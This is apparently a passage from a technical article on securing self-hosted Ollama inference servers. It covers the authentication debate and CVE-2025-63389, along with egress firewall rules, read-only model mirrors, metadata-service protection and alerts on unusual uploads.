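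Morgan explained in December 2024 that organisations authenticate in different ways, so "we try to keep Ollama focused on serving an http API". There is a good case for this, since one company may want single sign-on and another certificates, and existing proxies already support both. Code that checks logins can also have flaws, as GPUStack's did. The single key that most people asked for would let anyone who can chat also delete models, so an owner whose users need different permissions would need a proxy anyway.

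Other projects make the same choice. Loki, a system for storing logs, has no login, and Grafana's *Manage authentication* says operators must run a proxy in front of it. But Loki's standard Kubernetes package includes an nginx proxy by default, while Ollama users have to find and configure one themselves.

LeakIX objects that most people who run Ollama aren't system administrators and won't do this. It says they follow a quick-start guide, open the port to use the model from a second computer, and move on. It calls the maintainers' position negligence and argues that a key in an environment variable and about 20 lines of code would be enough. llama.cpp, whose code Ollama builds on, merged *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication* (ShadovvBeast, 2023) in December 2023, two months after the first request for authentication in Ollama.

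Most of the exposed Ollama APIs in Intruder's scan required some authentication, so LeakIX exaggerates when it says that nobody adds a proxy. Still, thousands of servers are open, which shows that the advice to add a proxy isn't reaching many of the people who need it.

An optional key wouldn't help people who never read about proxies, because they probably won't read about the key either. LeakIX's comparison with Redis, a widely used database, is more useful. Redis used to accept connections from every address without a password, and attackers compromised thousands of servers. Since version 3.2, released in 2016, its "protected mode" has refused outside connections until the owner configures access, so an owner who does nothing is safe from direct connections. MongoDB and Elasticsearch, two other databases, also changed their defaults after attacks on exposed servers.

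A protected mode in Ollama would break many working container setups until their owners changed a setting, because requests to a container usually arrive from outside its own loopback address. It also couldn't detect a tunnel or proxy running on the same machine without a login, because requests through it look local, as they did in GPUStack.

Even so, LeakIX has the better argument about defaults. Ollama could refuse outside connections until the owner sets a key or switches the protection off, and still leave single sign-on and roles to proxies. A person using a model on one laptop would notice no change. The maintainers' preference for proxies is a good reason to keep complex login systems out of Ollama, but it does little to justify accepting requests from strangers without a warning.

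### CVE-2025-63389 and Ollama's current position

The missing login is tracked as CVE-2025-63389, published in December 2025, whereas the model theft that Oligo reported has no CVE of its own. OSV's *GHSA-f6mr-38g8-39rg* (2025) gives the missing login a severity score of 9.3 because anyone who can reach the server over the network can manage its models without logging in.

The record's machine-readable field lists 0.13.5 as the last affected version, but its description covers versions only up to 0.12.3. The record lists no fixed version and, as of its February 2026 revision, no dispute by the maintainers.

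In late November 2026, Ollama still described its local API as needing no authentication, so the behaviour behind CVE-2025-63389 is still present in current releases. Updating won't fix this for an owner who shares the server, but a proxy that requires a login will, provided callers can't bypass it.

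## Limiting the server's outbound connections

An attacker may still get past the login and the endpoint filter, for example with an administrator's stolen password or through a flaw in the proxy. Outbound rules help even then, because they limit where the server can connect regardless of who sent the request.

An inference server needs very few outbound connections. Ollama answers a chat request by running a model from its own disk and returning the text over the connection the caller opened. When the models are local, pull and push are the only main endpoints that have to contact another machine, and many owners pull new models only occasionally. But stealing a model by push, pulling a file from a hostile registry and server-side request forgery (SSRF) all require the server to open a new connection to an address the attacker chose.

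Most servers can connect to any destination by default. AWS's *Restricting a VPC’s outbound traffic* warns that the default security group, the firewall around a rented machine, allows all outbound traffic. An egress allow list permits connections only to named destinations. Cyera recommends strict egress controls to prevent thefts like Bleeding Llama, and Cornelißen advises owners to allow only the registries they need.

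### A rule set for one server

Suppose the research group gives Ollama its own machine. The reverse proxy runs on a second machine, and a third holds a model mirror, an internal registry with copies of the models the group has approved. The administrator logs in to the Ollama machine over SSH through the proxy machine.

| Direction | Other machine | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound | Proxy, `10.20.0.10` | 11434 and 22 | Model requests and administration |
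| Outbound | Model mirror, `10.20.0.30` | 443 | Downloading approved models |
| Outbound | Internal DNS resolver, `10.20.0.53` | 53 | Finding the mirror's address |
| Both | Everything else | All | None, so the firewall refuses it |

On Linux, the group can write these rules for nftables, the system's built-in firewall:

```
table inet inference {
  chain input {
    type filter hook input priority 0; policy drop;
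    iifname "lo" accept
    ct state established accept
    ip saddr 10.20.0.10 tcp dport { 22, 11434 } accept
  }
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy drop;
    oifname "lo" accept
    ct state established accept
    ip daddr 10.20.0.30 tcp dport 443 accept
    ip daddr 10.20.0.53 meta l4proto { tcp, udp } th dport 53 accept
    log prefix "egress-refused " reject
  }
}
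```

The `established` lines allow replies in both directions, so the server can answer the proxy without being allowed to open connections to it. The last line logs each refused connection. The example assumes fixed IPv4 addresses and blocks all IPv6 traffic. Clock synchronisation and log forwarding would each need another line allowing traffic to one internal machine. If Ollama runs in a container, its traffic bypasses these two chains, so the owner has to put equivalent rules in Docker's `DOCKER-USER` chain.

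The `lo` lines permit loopback traffic, which Ollama needs to reach the processes that run its models. A redirected download could therefore still reach another program on the same machine, which is a good reason not to run a database or an administration page there.

Three requests from the server show whether the outbound rules work:

```bash
sudo -u ollama curl -m 5 -I https://mirror.example.org/v2/
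sudo -u ollama curl -m 5 -I https://example.com/
sudo -u ollama curl -m 5 http://169.254.169.254/
```

The first should return a response and the other two should fail. Any response from the third, even an error such as 401, means the server can reach the cloud metadata service.

### Four attacks against these rules

The proxy already refuses push, pull and create requests from ordinary users. In the cases below, the attacker has got past it and can send Ollama any request.

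| Attack | What the server tries to do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Push of a private model to `registry.example.net` | Look up the name, then connect | The resolver returns no address |
| Push of a file that holds leaked memory | The same, with a much smaller file | The resolver returns no address |
| Pull from `203.0.113.7` | Connect without a lookup | The firewall refuses the connection |
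| Pull that redirects to `169.254.169.254` | Fetch a manifest from the attacker's registry, then follow the redirect | The request for the manifest fails |

The resolver stops the two pushes only if it answers queries for internal names alone. An ordinary resolver would return the attacker's address, and the firewall would refuse the connection, so the model would still be safe. But the lookup would reach the name server for the attacker's domain, showing the attacker that the server had acted on the request. According to eSecurity Planet, attackers used DNS requests this way against other AI software to learn whether their commands had run. An intruder who can run code on the server can also encode stolen data in the names it looks up. The group could avoid DNS by writing the mirror's address into the server's `hosts` file.

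An outbound allow list blocks the transfer of a leaked-memory file as reliably as that of a 40 GB model, because the rule doesn't depend on file size. But the file stays on the server's disk and still contains other people's prompts. The administrator should keep a copy as evidence if there is an investigation, and otherwise delete it.

A pull from a bare IP address needs no DNS lookup, so a DNS filter alone would miss it. Rapid7 found likely traces of such pulls on many exposed servers, and this rule set would have blocked those pulls.

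The redirect attack in VulnCheck's advisory normally fails before the server receives the redirect. But an attacker who has taken over the mirror can send the redirect when the server fetches the manifest. The firewall must then block the connection to the metadata address, which some firewalls can't do.

### Which filters can check names

| Means | What it filters by | Can it filter by name? | Can it block cloud metadata? |
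|---|---|---|---|
| Host firewall | Address, port, local account | No | Yes |
| AWS security group | Address, port | No | No |
| Kubernetes network policy | Container group, address range, port | No, except through extensions | Usually, but worth testing |
| Forward proxy with domain rules | Host name, and the request itself if the proxy decrypts it | Yes | Only with a firewall that blocks direct connections |

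A host firewall runs on the server itself and can apply different rules to different accounts, so the administrator's tools can have more access than Ollama. An intruder who gains administrator rights can switch it off, so a company should repeat the most important rules on a firewall outside the server.

**A cloud security group** is outside the machine, so an intruder on the machine can't change it without cloud permissions. But AWS states that security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata service or to Amazon's DNS servers. Even a group that permits no outbound traffic would still let a redirected download read metadata. *AmazonDNS concepts* adds that network ACLs, AWS's other basic traffic filter, can't block its DNS server either. Owners can use AWS's separate DNS Firewall to allow lookups of only the mirror's name. *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* explains that this service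 checks DNS requests but not HTTPS, so it can't replace the address rules.

**A Kubernetes network policy** applies to pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes several ways in which a policy can look effective and not be:

- The policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports it.
- Policies add up. If one policy permits only the mirror and another permits every address, the pod can connect everywhere.
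- A pod can always exchange traffic with the machine it runs on.
- Most plugins ignore policies for pods that use the host's network directly.
- The standard policy can't log refused connections.

Some clusters can filter outbound traffic by domain name through an extension. The network plugin Cilium looks up the permitted names and allows the resulting addresses. These rules have all the limitations of address rules, according to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*. If a permitted site shares an address with other sites, as is common on content delivery networks, the rule allows traffic to those sites too. Google Cloud's version permits at most 50 addresses per policy, according to *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*.

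**A forward proxy** makes outbound connections on the server's behalf and checks the host name first. Owners point Ollama at one with the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable. Ollama advises against also setting `HTTP_PROXY`, which can interrupt connections from clients. A push with the insecure option uses plain HTTP, which `HTTPS_PROXY` doesn't cover, so Ollama would probably try to connect directly. Other programs on the machine can also ignore the variable. The firewall therefore has to refuse every outbound connection except those to the proxy.

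AWS Network Firewall filters by host name without such a setting, by reading the name that a client sends unencrypted at the start of an HTTPS connection. This works against a push, because Ollama takes the host name from the model's name. It works less well against malware, which can send a permitted name while connecting somewhere else.

With the mirror, the group needs none of this, because the mirror has a fixed internal address and a simple address rule is enough. Name filters are mainly useful for internet services, whose addresses change.

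Some owners permit outbound connections to every address but only on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. This gives little protection, because push uses HTTPS by default and an attacker's registry can listen on port 443. It does stop attackers who use other ports, as in the LiteLLM attack that Microsoft investigated, where the malware contacted a bare IP address on port 81. The same attackers also used sslip.io, a service that gives any IP address a domain name, to get around checks on a destination's reputation. A list of forbidden addresses is therefore easy to evade, but an allow list would have stopped both connections.

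### Public registries and read-only mirrors

Many small teams will want to allow connections to Ollama's public registry instead of running a mirror. Allowing only that registry stops pushes to an attacker's own host but leaves two gaps.

Public registries usually accept uploads at the same address that serves downloads. Docker, for example, labels its main registry host "Docker Pull/Push" in its list of hosts that a company firewall should permit. A filter that checks only the host name therefore can't block uploads without also blocking downloads. If the filter allows Ollama's registry, a stranger could still push a private model from a server signed in to Ollama to the owner's account.

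The second gap comes from the storage behind the registry. Ollama's registry redirects downloads to Cloudflare, and *How to Troubleshoot Slow `ollama pull` Model Downloads* gives the hosts as `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`. Anyone can rent storage from that service, so a wildcard rule also permits connections to an attacker's storage. Docker's own list names the exact storage host. Cloudera's *Model Hub in air-gapped installations* tells customers to permit `*.cloudfront.net`, which covers every customer of Amazon's content delivery network. As that title shows, vendors call a system "air-gapped" even when it can reach the internet through a proxy.

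Listing exact hostnames is safer but needs upkeep. *Download via Xet*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, lists changes to the site's download hosts in October 2024, February 2025, April 2025 and July 2026. After each change, downloads could fail for an owner with an old list, who may then be tempted to permit all outbound connections.

A read-only mirror closes both gaps. Downloading a model takes only `GET` and `HEAD` requests, whereas an upload needs other methods, such as `POST` to open the upload session. The group can put nginx in front of the mirror's registry program and refuse those methods:

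```nginx
location /v2/ {
    limit_except GET { deny all; }
    proxy_pass http://127.0.0.1:5000;
}
```

In nginx, permitting `GET` also permits `HEAD`. If someone makes Ollama push a model to the mirror, nginx rejects the upload. The administrator instead adds models by logging in to the mirror and uploading to port 5000, which other machines can't reach. The mirror should send the files itself, because a redirect to outside storage would fail at the firewall. It also shouldn't fetch missing models from the internet on request, or a stranger could use it to bring in any public model.

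Ollama's FAQ lists no setting that redirects short model names to a mirror. The short name `gemma4` still points to Ollama's public registry, so the administrator has to pull `mirror.example.org/library/gemma4` and can then copy it to the short name. A mirror doesn't make a malicious file safe, but a person decides which files enter.

A team without a mirror can filter HTTP methods at a forward proxy. The proxy has to decrypt the connection to see the method, so the server must trust the proxy's certificate. Ollama's documentation explains how to install it. Anyone who takes over the proxy can read the decrypted traffic. For more than one or two servers, a mirror is probably simpler.

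### Offline operation and cloud features

A server can also run with no outbound connections. The administrator downloads models on another computer, checks them and carries them over on a drive. Chat still works because the model files are local.

A server without internet access is harder to update. Ollama updates itself on macOS and Windows, while on Linux the owner runs an installation script that downloads the new version. Neither method works offline, so someone has to bring in each release by hand, along with updates for the operating system and graphics drivers. Offline servers therefore tend to fall behind, and colleagues who can reach the API can still exploit old flaws. Updating on a fixed date each month is better than waiting for a security notice, because Ollama released the Bleeding Llama fix without one.

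Internal mirrors for models and software updates suit most organisations better than complete isolation. Complete isolation makes sense when the data is so sensitive that even a mistake in a firewall rule would be unacceptable.

Owners can switch off Ollama's cloud features separately, by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` or `disable_ollama_cloud` in its configuration file. After a restart, the log should contain `Ollama cloud disabled: true`. The server then can't forward prompts to ollama.com, and strangers can't run cloud models on the owner's account, but the owner also loses cloud models and web search. Ollama's documentation doesn't list push or pull among the disabled features, so this setting doesn't replace a firewall.

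### Losses that need no outbound connection

Outbound rules don't stop data that the server returns in its replies. AWS security groups and Kubernetes policies allow replies to permitted inbound connections regardless of the outbound rules, and the nftables example does the same. Without this exception, nobody could use the server. A caller who gets through the proxy can therefore read a system prompt from the `show` endpoint, or question a model trained on confidential documents until it repeats some of them.

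The rules also don't prevent a caller from using the hardware, deleting a model or replacing one with an altered version built from files already on the server. Only the proxy's login and endpoint filter can prevent these actions, and backups limit the damage from a deletion.

### Keeping secrets and privileges off the server

Since some data may get out anyway, the owner should keep as little of value on the server as possible. An inference server with local models needs hardly any secrets, but it may have inherited some from whatever started it. This command lists the names of its environment variables without their values:

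```bash
sudo cat /proc/$(pgrep -ox ollama)/environ | tr '\0' '\n' | cut -d= -f1
```

Any environment variable whose name suggests a key, token or password should have a known reason to be there. `HTTPS_PROXY` is easy to overlook because its name doesn't suggest a secret, but the proxy address it holds can include a username and password. It doesn't need these credentials if the forward proxy recognises the server by its internal address.

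Ollama's standard Linux installer creates a separate account called `ollama`. Running the server under it instead of `root` limits which files a flaw can expose or overwrite. It also lets the owner write firewall rules for that account alone. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows such a rule for a web server, and a similar one for Ollama is:

```bash
sudo iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner ollama -d 169.254.169.254 -j REJECT
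```

If the metadata service is also reachable over IPv6, the owner needs a second rule for `fd00:ec2::254`. Neither rule covers a server in an ordinary Docker container.

On AWS, the owner can switch off the metadata service on individual machines, which is simpler if nothing on the machine uses it. Otherwise the owner can require a token, which a redirected download doesn't have. The hop limit setting controls how many network steps the reply containing the token may travel. At 1, the reply usually can't reach a program inside a container. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines that run Amazon Linux 2023 require a token by default but have a hop limit of 2 so that containers can use the service. An intruder who runs code in a container there can therefore still request a token.

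The metadata service can only hand out permissions that the machine has. Most inference servers need none. If a server has to load models from cloud storage, it should be able to read only the folder that holds them. Companies often reach such storage over a private connection, which AWS calls a VPC endpoint. AWS notes that the default policy for these endpoints grants full access, so an intruder might use their own credentials to copy data through the endpoint to their own storage. The owner should restrict the policy to the company's storage.

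### Alerts on uploads

With a strict allow list, any refused connection is worth an alert, because the server has no ordinary reason to contact an address outside the list. Such an attempt can be an early warning. In another attack that Microsoft investigated, on the document search system RAGFlow, the server contacted an outside testing service several days before the attackers ran code on it.

Owners who allow connections to a public registry also need to limit how much data the server can send. A sensible limit depends on how much the server normally uploads and where the owner measures that traffic.

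Suppose the server downloads a 42 GB model. Its computer confirms the data it receives with small packets, typically one of 52 bytes for every two packets of 1,448 bytes:

42,000,000,000 ÷ (2 × 1,448) × 52 ≈ 750,000,000 bytes

A firewall that counts all outbound traffic could therefore record 750 MB of uploads during an ordinary download. If that is the highest hourly total in four weeks of records, doubling it gives a threshold of 1.5 GB per hour for each destination. Uploading a stolen 42 GB model at 1 Gbit/s would exceed this threshold after 12 seconds, but uploading a leaked-memory file of a few megabytes would not trigger it.

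A forward proxy can count only the data sent inside the connection, which during a download consists of short requests. If the highest hourly total in four weeks is 0.8 MB, the threshold can be 1.6 MB per hour, which is low enough to also catch many files containing leaked memory. Every prompt to a cloud model is an upload and would inflate the total, so the owner should count that traffic separately.

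Small uploads can stay below any volume threshold. The attackers in the LiteLLM case sent stolen database records in small pieces and had three download tools ready in case one failed. An alert for any destination the server hasn't contacted in the past four weeks is more likely to catch such uploads than a limit on volume.

A fast connection can send a large model within minutes, and some proxies log a connection's size only after it closes. For large models, the owner should therefore have the firewall cut a connection automatically when it passes the threshold. If the alarm is false, the administrator can restart the interrupted download.
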